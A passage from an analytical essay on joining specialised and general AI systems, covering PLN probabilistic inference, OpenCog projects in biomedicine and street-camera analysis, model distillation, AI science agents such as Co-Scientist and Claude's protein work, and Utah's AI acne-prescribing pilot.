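P(C|A) is the probability that a gene is in C if it is in A. The first part of the sum, for fly genes in the pathway, is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The second part covers the 20 per cent of fly genes outside the pathway. No one has measured what share of these influence longevity, so the formula calculates it from the totals. Longevity genes make up 0.20 of all genes, and those in the pathway account for 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The remaining 0.14 must be spread over the 90 per cent of all genes outside the pathway, a rate of about 0.156. Multiplying this by 0.2 adds 0.03, bringing the total to about 0.51.

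General knowledge can now change the result. Suppose the figure of 60 per cent came mostly from experiments on flies. A broader store of knowledge might include the facts that laboratory flies live for weeks in bottles while people live for decades among infections and accidents, and that humans often have several versions of a gene where flies have one. If reasoning from these facts lowers P(C|B) from 0.6 to 0.3, the answer falls from slightly more likely than not to rather unlikely, at about 0.28. The longevity program does not need to be edited for this to happen.

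The formula depends on the independence assumption that, once we know whether a gene is in the pathway, its membership of the fly list is irrelevant. Suppose the pathway has two branches, one that mainly controls growth and another that affects ageing in people, and all the fly genes in the pathway lie in the growth branch. Then none of those genes would influence human longevity, although 60 per cent of the pathway as a whole does. The true probability would be nearer 0.03 than 0.51. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, calls the assumption crude and points out that other methods of probabilistic reasoning make similar ones.

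He also gives two alternatives. One is another PLN formula, which treats concepts as circles in a space of features and calculates how far they are likely to overlap. The other comes from the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a rival reasoning system developed by Pei Wang, which does without overall probabilities such as P(B) and P(C). Applied to the fly genes, the three formulas give very similar strengths:

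| Formula | With P(C\|B) = 0.6 | With P(C\|B) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| PLN, assuming independence | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| PLN, treating concepts as circles | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| NARS | 0.52 | 0.28 |

In this case, replacing 0.6 with 0.3 matters far more than the choice of formula. Much of the value of a shared graph would therefore come from getting the premises right, and common sense could help with that.

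Joining separate domains makes this harder, because overall probabilities depend on the context. Goertzel notes that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and much less probable in cosmic physics. A care home and a genetics laboratory would also have different figures for many things. The fly example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the graph takes P(C) from a database of every human gene, in which only 1 per cent influence longevity, but takes the other numbers from the study. The formula then calculates that minus 5.6 per cent of the genes outside the pathway influence longevity. A program can check for impossible results like this, but it can't detect a number from the wrong context if the result is possible.

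Confidence also falls as chains of inference get longer. When the overall probabilities are very uncertain, the confidence PLN assigns to a conclusion is roughly the product of the confidence values of its premises, so ten premises at 0.9 each give a conclusion at about 0.35. This is a sensible way to treat a long argument, but a chain from fly genetics to the behaviour of a care robot would probably end in a conclusion too weak for the robot to rely on.

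### Which inference to make next

A graph with millions of facts allows an enormous number of inferences, nearly all of them pointless. If every conclusion could combine with fifty others, there would be more than 300 million possible chains of five steps. Goertzel and colleagues describe inference control, which means choosing which steps to take in which situation, as the biggest challenge for PLN and every other logical reasoning system.

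They plan to let the system learn this from its own history. It would start with simple problems and record the steps it took. It would then search the record for sequences that had worked well in particular contexts, and use these to choose its steps on slightly harder problems. In 2023 they believed the approach mainly needed more data and computing power, and they made it a focus of their next phase of work.

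Until this works, a shared graph only partly solves the hospital's problem. The graph may contain both the prescription for tetracycline and the fact that people die if they lose too much water. But of all the inferences the rule engine could make, it still has to make the one that combines these two facts before the patient dies.

Developers often value logic because people can inspect it, but this advantage has limits. Goertzel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a statement with 500 nested uses of "for every" and "there is" would be no easier to understand than the weights of a neural network. He thought that most of what a logic-based AI learned from experience would be opaque to people unless someone did extra work to simplify it, but that logic would make this work easier.

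### Joining street cameras at Cisco

In the late 2010s, Goertzel's team used OpenCog in a commercial project that followed his order, with the specialised systems first and the graph afterwards. The networking company Cisco had trained a separate neural network to analyse video from each street camera, because it could not transfer what one network had learned to the next camera. The team fed the outputs of all the networks into OpenCog's graph, then looked for patterns in the combined data and reasoned about them.

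Goertzel said this worked well for the application. In SiliconANGLE's *SingularityNET and Cisco aim to make humanlike 'artificial general intelligence' real* (2019), the Cisco engineer Hugo Latapie said the system had learned some things by itself, such as where the roads and pavements were, and could pick out jaywalkers, collisions and cars on the pavement. He added that Cisco was considering deploying it.

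A later talk by Latapie (2023), *Scalable Real-time Actionable Insights From Network Telemetry and Video Data*, lists results for a 2018 project called Deep Fusion, which also mapped safety in city streets. The slides do not mention OpenCog, but the aim and date suggest that this is the same work or closely related. Deep Fusion calibrated itself in one minute, whereas the previous method required people to set up each camera by hand and readjust it weekly. It was more than 90 per cent accurate for near misses, jaywalking and speeding, but unstable at detecting wrong-way vehicles.

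Saving that manual work is a benefit, but the slides don't compare Deep Fusion with a version that pooled the cameras' outputs without reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning added. A later Cisco video system, from 2020, counted people and recognised faces and number plates with no reasoning component. It became a finished product with about ten initial deployments before privacy violations ruined the launch. By 2023 Latapie was presenting work with other reasoning engines, including NARS.

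The technical connection between OpenCog and the neural networks was less satisfactory, and Goertzel called it "kind of clunky". When a neural network makes an error, training traces the error back through the calculations that led to it and slightly adjusts the numbers involved. PyTorch, the software the team used for its networks, records the calculations in a computation graph so that training can do this. The connection was awkward because OpenCog needed access to this graph while it was reasoning, which its designers had not planned for in the 2000s.

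Potapov and colleagues explain the problem with the obvious solution, in which each PLN formula converts truth values into PyTorch's format, calculates a result and converts it back into an ordinary truth value. Each conversion breaks the record of the calculation, so the two parts of the system can exchange results but can't learn from each other's errors, because an error in the final conclusion cannot be traced to the network or premise that caused it.

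They solved this by keeping the truth values in PyTorch's format throughout and rewriting the PLN formulas to work on them in that format, so that a chain of inferences produces one unbroken record. They tested this on invented apples and bananas of various colours. The program inferred how likely each apple was to be green and compared this with the apple's actual colour. Training then adjusted the strength of "apples are green" until it matched the proportion of green apples. They acknowledge that simple counting would have given the same number, but counting is of little use when the error could be anywhere in a long chain of inferences.

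They also let the program learn the formulas themselves. If it learns a formula and the truth values at the same time, its conclusions can be right even though the truth values no longer mean anything. For example, the program might store 0.1 for "apples are green" when the true proportion is 0.3, along with a formula that turns 0.1 back into 0.3. This would do no harm within one application, but a second application reading the same graph would treat 0.1 as the true proportion, which defeats the purpose of sharing the graph. Potapov and colleagues suggest training on examples in which some of the truth values are already known, though they would prefer a more principled solution.

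Hyperon's designers have tried to make such connections easier. Goertzel and colleagues describe giving a whole neural network the same interface as the Atomspace, so that a process can query it as though it were another part of the graph. Software then has to translate between formal queries and either ordinary language or the activity inside the network. The designers also want to enlarge the graph until it holds at least as much information as large language models absorb in training. By 2023 they had tested a distributed version on five servers with 300 million nodes and links.

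A looser connection is sometimes enough. *Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures* (2018) describes a photo search system in which neural networks recognised the objects and OpenCog handled the knowledge about them. The paper reports practical benefits even though the two parts were not tightly integrated. If such results are typical, many applications could do without the deeper sharing that Goertzel's theory requires.

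### Putting a general model in front

The hospital could also let the language model handle every case and treat the prescribing program as a tool. This is now a common way of combining general and specialised systems, and it works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the patient and a list of the programs it can use.
2. If one of them would help, the model writes a request in the format that program accepts.
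3. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
4. The model continues from there, either by calling another program or by giving an answer.

In the cholera case, the model would request a prescription and get back two weeks of tetracycline. Since the patient is also described as losing litres of water, the model should add that he needs fluids at once. Every case passes through the model, so it doesn't need a signal that this one is unusual.

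Goertzel and colleagues planned a similar division of labour for science problems. The language model would supply common sense, PLN would supply logic, and PLN would call a computer algebra program for calculations. In one sample problem, 100 ferrets arrive on a large island with unlimited resources, their population grows at a rate of 1.3 a year, and the task is to find how many there will be after ten years. The algebra program can easily multiply 100 by *e*^13 to get about 44 million. The system needs common sense to interpret the question and to accept the premise of unlimited resources, although no real island could hold that many ferrets.

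They gave logic to PLN because they thought that language models failed badly at purely formal reasoning. GPT-4 could already solve problems like the one about the ferrets, and language models have since become far better at mathematics. It still makes sense to call an algebra program, which is fast and exact, but the case for giving the reasoning to a separate engine is weaker.

The general model's role in the system also matters. Latapie showed an Android app that combined a speech recogniser, an object detector, the language model GPT-3 and a version of NARS. A user could tell it in ordinary speech to message John Smith if it detected a fire, and to call the emergency services if it detected a fire and a person. GPT-3 turned the words into commands, and NARS applied them to the detector's output. Under these rules, someone blowing out birthday candles could set off an emergency call if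 the detector labelled the candles as a fire. GPT-3 had probably been trained on plenty of text about birthdays, but it only translated the instructions and did not judge the scene.

Goertzel has since built a system that is closer to this approach. In an undated newsletter, *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he describes an agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets language models carry out tasks on a computer. The agent uses the Atomspace as its long-term and working memory, which gives it explicit knowledge that it can revise and reason about. He says it makes only light use of Hyperon's symbolic reasoning so far. The language model therefore appears to supply most of the agent's breadth, while the Atomspace supplies a memory that people can inspect and correct.

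Tool use can fail when the general model answers from memory instead of calling the specialist, leaves out a detail the specialist needs, or rejects a correct answer because it looks odd. A good specialist is most valuable when its answer is surprising, but that is also when a general model is most likely to overrule it. Better general models make fewer of these errors, but developers still have to test the whole system, because testing the specialist alone would not reveal them.

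### Reading a specialist's internal numbers

A tool normally returns words or a few numbers, but a specialised network produces much richer information while computing its answer. A network trained on DNA, for example, turns each stretch of sequence into long lists of numbers that reflect patterns it has learned from many genomes. A developer can pass these lists, instead of the network's answer, directly to a general model and train that model to use them.

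BioReason, a 2025 system from the University of Toronto and collaborators, joins a DNA network to a language model. The user supplies a normal DNA sequence, a mutated version and a question in English. The DNA network converts the sequences into lists of numbers, and a small connecting layer translates these into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then processes the mutation and the question together and writes out its reasoning before naming a disease.

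In one example, the mutation affects a gene called *PFN1*, whose protein helps build the cell's internal skeleton. BioReason linked the mutation, step by step, to a faulty protein, the breakdown of transport inside nerve cells, and finally amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The last steps draw on general medical knowledge that a network trained only on DNA would lack.

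The system's developers reported that accuracy rose from 88 to 97 per cent on a test of linking mutations to diseases, based on a public database of biological pathways. They reported an average improvement of 15 per cent over models with a single type of input on predicting the effects of mutations. The gain on the pathway test removes about three-quarters of the errors, but the test covers only a few dozen diseases and the questions describe the relevant pathway. A laboratory that does not know which pathway a new mutation affects has a much harder problem.

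The written reasoning also calls for some caution, because a language model could produce a convincing account of *PFN1* and nerve disease from the gene's name alone, making little use of the DNA. Researchers could test for this by replacing the sequence with an unrelated one and checking whether the answer changes. The method also requires training examples that pair the specialist's input with questions and answers in words. These exist for well-studied genes but are scarcer for inputs such as readings from the touch sensors on a care robot's hands.

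Goertzel's team had run into a related difficulty in 2020, when it tried to extract grammar rules from a language model. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that one could use sentences of known structure to train a program to work out a sentence's structure from the model's internal numbers. But the grammar was scattered across the network and did not look like recognisable rules.

The team therefore used the language model to test grammar rules proposed by a separate program. For each rule, the program generated some sentences that followed it and some that broke it. If the model assigned a higher probability to the sentences that followed the rule, that was evidence for the rule. This seemed to work better than looking for the rules inside the network. It also joins two systems without requiring either to use the other's internal format, although it only helps where the network can give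 a meaningful score.

### Training specialists from a general model and merging them

In the remaining approach, developers copy a general model several times, train each copy further in a single field, and then transfer what the copies have learned back into one model. They usually do this by distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of one or more others.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025. It trained specialists from the same pretrained model in six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agent coding and agent search. Each specialist learned mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The specialists then wrote worked examples in their fields, and DeepSeek trained the final model on all of them.

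According to DeepSeek, the model that learned from these examples was only slightly worse than the specialists in their own fields, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek ran that last stage on all fields together. A model trained on one field after another tends to lose some of its earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A student that learns from someone else's worked examples sees only good solutions, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own errors. Xiaomi, the electronics company, tried to avoid this with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from the same period. It also trained several specialised teachers, but the student wrote its own answers. The teacher for the relevant field then scored each word or part of a word by the probability the teacher would have given it at that point. A student that made a mistake in the third line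 of a proof would therefore get feedback on that line, not just a mark for the whole proof.

Xiaomi reported that the student roughly matched its best teacher in each field, scoring slightly higher on some tests and slightly lower on others. It is impressive that one model can hold several specialists' skills with so little loss in performance. But the result doesn't show that the skills help one another. Showing that would require the student to do clearly better in a field than a teacher trained for that field alone.

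Both companies had all their data in one place. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, is for organisations that cannot share theirs. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network with several interchangeable blocks called experts and a router that chooses which experts handle each piece of text. A hospital, for example, gets a copy of a public model and trains a new expert on its own records, alongside a frozen copy of the public expert. Every contributor uses the same frozen expert, so the new experts stay compatible even though nobody trains them together. The hospital then shares its expert without sharing its records, and the others can remove that expert if the hospital later withdraws.

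The institute tested this with seven fields, including news, code, mathematics and academic papers, using datasets that stood in for private ones. Over 31 tests, the combined model's average score was 41 per cent higher than the public model's in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 30 to about 42. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the public model had seen little material from certain fields. A more informative comparison is with other ways of merging separately trained models, which FlexOlmo outperformed by about 10 per cent on average. It also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computing.

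However, a router can choose the wrong experts. It selects them from the text alone, and a question that spans two fields may not look much like a question from either. If a nurse asks why a resident keeps falling after a change of tablets, the useful knowledge may be divided between an expert on drugs and an expert on care. The router can select both, but they have never trained together on such a question.

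All three projects started with broad knowledge and then added specialised knowledge, the reverse of the order Goertzel proposed. The specialists began as copies of a model already trained on a large amount of general text, from which it had learned a good deal of common sense.

The order affects which systems developers can merge. FlexOlmo's experts fit together because they were trained around the same public model. MiMo's teachers can score a student word by word because teachers and student divide text into the same units. A program like MYCIN and the controller of a care robot have no such common origin, so developers cannot combine them in these ways. With DeepSeek's method, however, any system that produces good worked examples can serve as a teacher, including one made of handwritten rules. Separately built applications could therefore contribute to a general model, but only as sources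 of training data, and the general model would have to exist already.

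## How far has biomedical inference come by this route?

Biomedical inference means drawing new hypotheses about genes, drugs and disease from existing data and publications. A well-known early example needed almost no computing. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, and others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers lose circulation in the cold. No paper connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

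Swanson's argument has almost the same form as OpenCog's inference about sparrows, and a program with a large graph of medical facts could make millions of such inferences.

Biomedicine appeals to people who build reasoning systems partly because data is scarce. In Lifespan Research Institute's *Rejuve.AI*, an interview about a longevity company he co-founded, Goertzel argued that language models do well because their training text contains countless variations of the same sentence. In biology, he said, the samples would be tiny compared with the complexity of human bodies even if every hospital opened its records. A logic engine might make up for some of the missing data by using what biologists already know.

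Causes in biology also interact in complicated ways. The evolutionary geneticist Michael Rose thinks that much of ageing comes from genes with several effects, so a change that helps a young body can harm an older one. Goertzel (2010), in *AIs, Superflies, and the Path to Immortality*, concluded that human minds cope poorly with such networks and that the field would need an "Artificial Biologist". He thought developers could build one by teaching biology to a general AI, by giving commonsense knowledge to a collection of narrow data-analysis programs, or by joining a bioinformatics toolkit to an AI that had common sense and creativity. The last two are versions of the proposal to start from specialised systems.

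### The Methuselah flies

Goertzel founded a company called Biomind in 2002 to apply AI to genetic data. Its best-known project analysed fruit flies that Rose had been breeding for long life since the 1970s. By 2010 the longest-lived lines were approaching five times the normal lifespan, had stronger hearts and recovered better from infections. Genescient, a company that Rose founded, was using the flies to look for drugs.

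Biomind had data on how active each gene was in long-lived and ordinary flies. Its programs picked out the genes that best distinguished the two groups. They also looked for hubs, genes that interact with unusually many others. A gene that was much more of a hub in the long-lived flies was a candidate for helping to control lifespan. The team then searched databases for drugs and food supplements with known connections to the selected genes.

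The analysis found a very large number of altered genes and no small set that explained the effect. A Genescient vice-president, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Genescient on Genescient* (2011), said that more than a hundred genes were linked to ageing. Goertzel named some of the supplements but kept the list of drugs secret. He pointed out that people already suspected all the top supplements of improving human health in old age, and thought this suggested the research was on the right track.

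The result may only reflect how the databases work. If ageing researchers have studied a supplement heavily, the databases will connect it to many genes, and it will rank highly for almost any long list of genes. The team could have checked this by running the same search on randomly chosen genes, but Goertzel does not mention such a check. He wrote that the genetic results were still unpublished.

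He later made a much bigger claim in the interview about Rejuve.AI, where he said that earlier work had tried supplements in flies and then in people, and had found compounds that could reverse mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease. He cited no study, and no published trial appears to support it. Such a treatment would be one of the most important in medicine, so the claim needs stronger evidence than an interview.

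Rejuve Biotech, a sister company, continues the work with Genescient. Its *Methuselah Flies Project* page lists lifespans of 30 days for ordinary flies, 75 for one long-lived group and 150 for the longest-lived. Goertzel has since described flies that live five to eight times as long as normal ones, and says they are better than those in the published research. The company has not said which of the flies' advantages carry over to people, and no drug or treatment from the project seems to have been published.

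### Seventeen very old people

Goertzel and Michael Duncan, a biologist who works on AI, applied MOSES, another part of OpenCog, to the genomes of 17 supercentenarians, people who had lived to at least 110. MOSES evolves short logical formulas by keeping those that sort the examples best, changing them slightly and testing them again. A formula might be "carries variant X and does not carry variant Y", and if it is true of a person, the program classifies that person as a supercentenarian.

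An undated slide deck by Goertzel, *Advanced AI for Longevity Genomics*, reports the result. The team compared the 17 with 230 healthy women aged 80 or over. MOSES produced five formulas, and all five had perfect accuracy on people outside its training data.

There are good reasons to distrust this. All five formulas depend on a single variant in a gene called *MAGIX*, and one formula consists of that variant alone. The scientists who sequenced what appear to be the same 17 genomes looked for rare variants of this kind and found no single cause of extreme longevity, according to ISB (2014), a research institute that took part. They would almost certainly have found a variant that perfectly identified the supercentenarians.

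The two groups' genomes also came from different institutions, and the slides show that the supercentenarians had almost 30 per cent more variants each. A difference that large probably comes from how the laboratories sequenced or processed the DNA. If so, MOSES could have got a perfect score by sorting the genomes by laboratory.

The tests were also very small. Each held back a fifth of the data, which would include only three or four supercentenarians. One formula requires a variant in the gene *PSMD9* and another requires its absence, so they cannot both classify the same supercentenarian correctly. If both scored perfectly, they must have been tested on different supercentenarians.

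A larger analysis in the same slides compared 783 people over 80, some healthy and some chronically ill. Its formulas classified about 85 per cent of new cases correctly. That accuracy is less suspicious, but some of the variants MOSES used most had odd frequencies. One in the gene *IL19* had a frequency of 20 per cent in this data but about 70 per cent in reference populations, which again suggests a technical problem.

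Longevity research had already had a prominent failure of this sort. Alzforum's *Studying the Oldest Old* describes a 2010 study of more than a thousand centenarians that used 150 gene variants to predict, with 77 per cent accuracy, who would reach a very old age. The researchers retracted it a year later, blaming errors in a genotyping chip and poor quality control. Hinds, Do and Wu, of the genetic testing company 23andMe, had also criticised how it measured accuracy. The study chose its candidate variants using data that included the people it later used for testing, which can make a model look far better than it is.

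Nobody seems to have tested the *MAGIX* result in a laboratory. A later Rejuve document, *Interaction of Crowdsourced models with OpenCog Hyperon in the GCN*, mentions "novel, promising hypotheses" about the supercentenarians' variants but does not state any of them.

### Reasoning about genes

The team used PLN, OpenCog's method for uncertain reasoning, to connect such patterns with existing knowledge. In one example from Goertzel's slides, MOSES found that the gene *LY96* was unusually active in people in their nineties. PLN was then applied to data from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that categorises genes by what they do. *LY96* was in 25 categories, several of which concerned immunity and inflammation. It shared these with *TBK1*, a gene that earlier research had linked to longer life. PLN therefore inferred that high activity of *LY96* might also favour a long life.

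In *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination*, Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues (2015) present this way of combining MOSES and PLN as a case study of cognitive synergy. It is a fair example of what they mean by the term, since MOSES finds a pattern and PLN relates it to known biology. The inference is weak, however, because two genes can be in the same category even if one promotes a process and the other inhibits it.

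By 2020 the team was running PLN on the Bio-Atomspace, its graph of biological knowledge, which also held results from longevity studies. Goertzel, Duncan and colleagues (2020) give an example of PLN's inferences, which they call very simple, in *Embedding Vector Differences Can Be Aligned With Uncertain Intensional Logic Differences*. PLN concludes that the gene *ITPR3* belongs to a set of genes that become more active with age, partly because *ITPR3* resembles another gene in that set.

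The conclusion has a strength of 0.12 and a confidence of 0.06. In PLN, these values mean that the statement is probably false, but that there is very little evidence either way. One premise relies on a category that covers about 55 per cent of genes, according to the figure printed beside it, so a biologist learns almost nothing from the fact that *ITPR3* is in it. More complex inferences may do better, but Goertzel and colleagues do not print any, and they report no laboratory test.

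The team mainly studied how to choose which inference to make, the problem that had held PLN back. A program took many walks through the graph, treated each walk as a sentence, and gave every node a list of numbers based on its usual neighbours. Subtracting these lists gave sensible results. The difference between B cells and T cells, two kinds of immune cell, was about the same whether the nodes concerned how the cells multiply or how they mature. The team called the work preliminary, but hoped that nodes whose lists fell between those of a premise and a conclusion would be useful intermediate steps.

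The team also expected the method to work for everyday concepts, but that required a large Atomspace of everyday knowledge, which they were still building. The biomedical system was therefore reasoning without the common sense it was supposed to have under the proposal. The team does not seem to have published any biomedical result since then that depends on combining biomedical and everyday knowledge.

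Other researchers have had more success with biomedical graphs. *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems* (2025) describes PROTON, a neural network trained on a graph that combines 36 sources of data about the human brain. It learned to predict links between genes, cell types, drugs and other items, and classified about 82 per cent of test links correctly. Some of its hypotheses then held up in molecular experiments, in clinical data and in organoids, which are small pieces of tissue grown in a dish.

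PROTON is good evidence that a specialised system can produce useful biomedical hypotheses from a graph, but it does not use PLN and was not given general common sense. It also had access to laboratories. In the Rejuve.AI interview, Goertzel said his team was generating hypotheses with Hyperon and neural networks, but setting up collaborations to test them was slow. This may explain some of the missing results, since a good hypothesis can go untested for years.

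An easier test would be to measure whether the graph improves the hypotheses. *HypoKG* (2026) shows how to set this up. Its benchmark uses 550 paths through a biochemical graph, each connecting an enzyme to a rare disease. Six language models write hypotheses about the connection, given either the two ends alone or the whole path. A similar comparison for the Bio-Atomspace would show what the graph and PLN add to a language model.

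### The age calculator

Rejuve's public app estimates biological age, meaning how far a person's body has aged compared with the average. Its developers started from NHANES, a large American health survey, and chose about 150 blood-test and questionnaire variables closely related to age and health. Rejuve's chief executive, Jasmine Smith, told the Lifespan Research Institute that she would call the result a calculator rather than a clock, and that biological age has no standard clinical definition.

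Goertzel said that such models predict a person's likely death much better than chance. But most users cannot supply most of the 150 variables, so the estimates they get are considerably less certain. He also said that the app gave users only limited help in understanding its estimates, although transparency is supposed to be one of the strengths of OpenCog's approach.

The useful test for this application would be whether the estimate predicts illness or death in people whose data the developers had not used. Rejuve does not appear to have published such a test. It also has not reported whether PLN took over the calculation as planned or improved the estimates.

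### Duncan's case against relying on language models

Duncan, who leads the AI work at Rejuve Biotech, gave several reasons why biology needs more than language models in the 2023 Hyperon paper by Goertzel and colleagues. Some of those reasons have held up better than others.

He started with bias in the literature. Scientists have published a great deal about a small share of human genes, so a model trained on their papers will tend to repeat what scientists already believe. This is still a reasonable worry, but it applies to knowledge graphs too. The Gene Ontology draws on the same literature, and PLN can do little with a gene that nobody has studied, because there are few categories to compare.

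Language models can help people find these gaps. Anthropic describes a Claude-based program called MozzareLLM, which the doctoral student Matteo Di Bernardo built with the biologist Iain Cheeseman. Given a cluster of genes, it suggests what process they share and flags the ones scientists have studied little. Cheeseman estimates he can remember what about 5,000 genes do, and he used to spend hundreds of hours interpreting such clusters.

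Language models now write and run scientific software, often for hours at a time. Duncan's claim that they could not build numerical simulations, because this takes many steps of complex reasoning, is therefore no longer true in general. The models still depend on someone having measured the right things, and nobody has the data for the whole-body simulation of ageing that Goertzel would like to build.

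Duncan's complaint about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, has held up better. Anthropic reports a test in which several research agents had to retrieve sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the researchers gave them *gget virus*, an ordinary program that always returns the same result for the same query. Duncan was right that the model needed something else, but here it needed a dependable search tool, which is much simpler than a reasoning engine.

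Explicit logic may still have a role. *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes language models and knowledge graphs as complementary, and graphs as crucial where precision matters.

Duncan's remaining reason was that language models learn biology only from text, without contact with laboratory equipment or data. Researchers have started to provide that contact. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026) describes language-model agents connected to automated equipment that grows cells and measures the chemicals they produce. The agents also use logical rules and a fixed vocabulary, because language models "often struggle with logical structures". This is close to the hybrid Duncan wanted, although it is built around a language model.

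### What general models have done

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in 2025, runs many copies of its general model Gemini in different roles. Some propose hypotheses, some criticise them, and others rank them by comparing pairs. A team trying to return old cells to a younger state asked Co-Scientist for genetic factors to test. According to Google DeepMind's *Fast-tracking genetic leads to reverse cellular aging*, the system searched tens of thousands of papers and proposed more than 20 factors. Laboratory tests confirmed a couple of them, and the treated cells seemed younger and worked better.

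This is the kind of problem Rejuve works on, and the general model got as far as a positive laboratory result. People chose the goal, ran the experiments and decided what counted as success. Whether a couple of hits from 20 candidates is very good or fairly ordinary depends on how often biologists' own guesses succeed, which Google DeepMind does not report.

Another test of Co-Scientist was more striking but harder to interpret. A team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before the team published its answer, Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation in two days. However, it had access to one of the team's earlier papers, which contained an important part of the idea.

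In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced Robin, a system that used separate language-model agents to search the literature and analyse data. Robin suggested treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. People tested its proposed drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. The cell tests did not show whether ripasudil would help patients.

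Its successor, Kosmos, reads about 1,500 papers and writes tens of thousands of lines of analysis code in one run. Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from its reports and found that about 79 per cent were accurate. They found Kosmos much less reliable at interpreting results than at analysing data. A biologist could use such a report to decide what to look at next, but would have to check anything important.

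Specialised tools clearly improve these systems. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, a Stanford agent that can use many biological programs and databases. Experts rated its plans for copying pieces of DNA at about 4.5 out of 5, as high as plans by human experts and much higher than those by the language model Claude 4 Sonnet on its own. A DNA synthesis laboratory followed one of the plans successfully.

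Anthropic's work on protein binders, published in August 2026, shows how far this division of labour can go. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing programs that design and fold proteins, and selected the best candidates. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* adds that people gave it a protocol of about 16,000 words and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Some of its binders worked in the laboratory, and on certain targets they beat binders designed by human experts.

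Claude relied on a long protocol and used specialised networks, which scientists had spent years developing, to calculate the protein structures. Goertzel was right to expect specialised biomedical programs to be valuable parts of a larger system. But a general model that already had broad knowledge learned to use these programs as they were, so their developers did not have to put them on a shared graph or redesign them around common sense.

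### The CRISPR-like enzymes

The most disputed result so far concerns CRISPR, a defence system in which bacteria store pieces of viral DNA and use enzymes to cut up any virus that matches. Biologists have adapted it to edit genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system that resembled CRISPR. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and noticed an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did.

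Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had been discussing that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If this is correct, two groups reached the finding separately, which makes it more credible, and the Copenhagen team was probably first.

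Mestre's point about guidance is harder for outsiders to answer. The agents certainly ran the search, using databases that biologists had filled over decades. But asking 950 agents to find something interesting in viral DNA is very different from telling them which families of enzymes to examine and what pattern to look for. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the instructions and the agents' records. Biologists would still need to find out in the laboratory what the enzymes do.

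None of these projects shows that a general model can do biomedical research without people or specialised tools, but they do have published laboratory results, which the OpenCog projects have lacked for more than fifteen years. Money explains part of the difference, because Google and Anthropic can spend far more on computing and experiments than Rejuve can. A team with a modest budget could still have published the accuracy of the age calculator or repeated the supercentenarian analysis with better controls.

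The same is true of university research on ageing. *An AI-Based System Has Found a Potential Longevity Drug* describes how Vadim Gladyshev and his colleagues used AI to reanalyse a large public archive of gene-activity experiments. They identified many possible treatments, then gave one drug to mice and found that it reduced signs of frailty. In 2010, Biomind had similarly searched gene-activity data for existing drugs that might extend healthy life.

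### Prescribing acne cream in Utah

The law can also require medical systems to be narrow. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah would let the company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's appointment. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

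Doctors will check the system less as it issues more prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The system can choose only from a short list of products.

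The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's exemption from the normal rules to services in its approved proposal. Nolla must follow the safety procedures in that proposal, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's outputs. The state says explicitly that it is not endorsing the technology.

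MYCIN could not have treated acne, because its programmers had given it no knowledge of the subject. Current general models can discuss almost any skin complaint, and some of that breadth is useful even for treating acne. The system should notice if a patient mentions that she is trying to become pregnant, which rules out some acne creams, or describes a rash that is not acne. But even if it recognises eczema and knows the right cream, it is not allowed to prescribe that cream unless Nolla and the state agencies sign an amendment.

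## How far have eldercare robots come?

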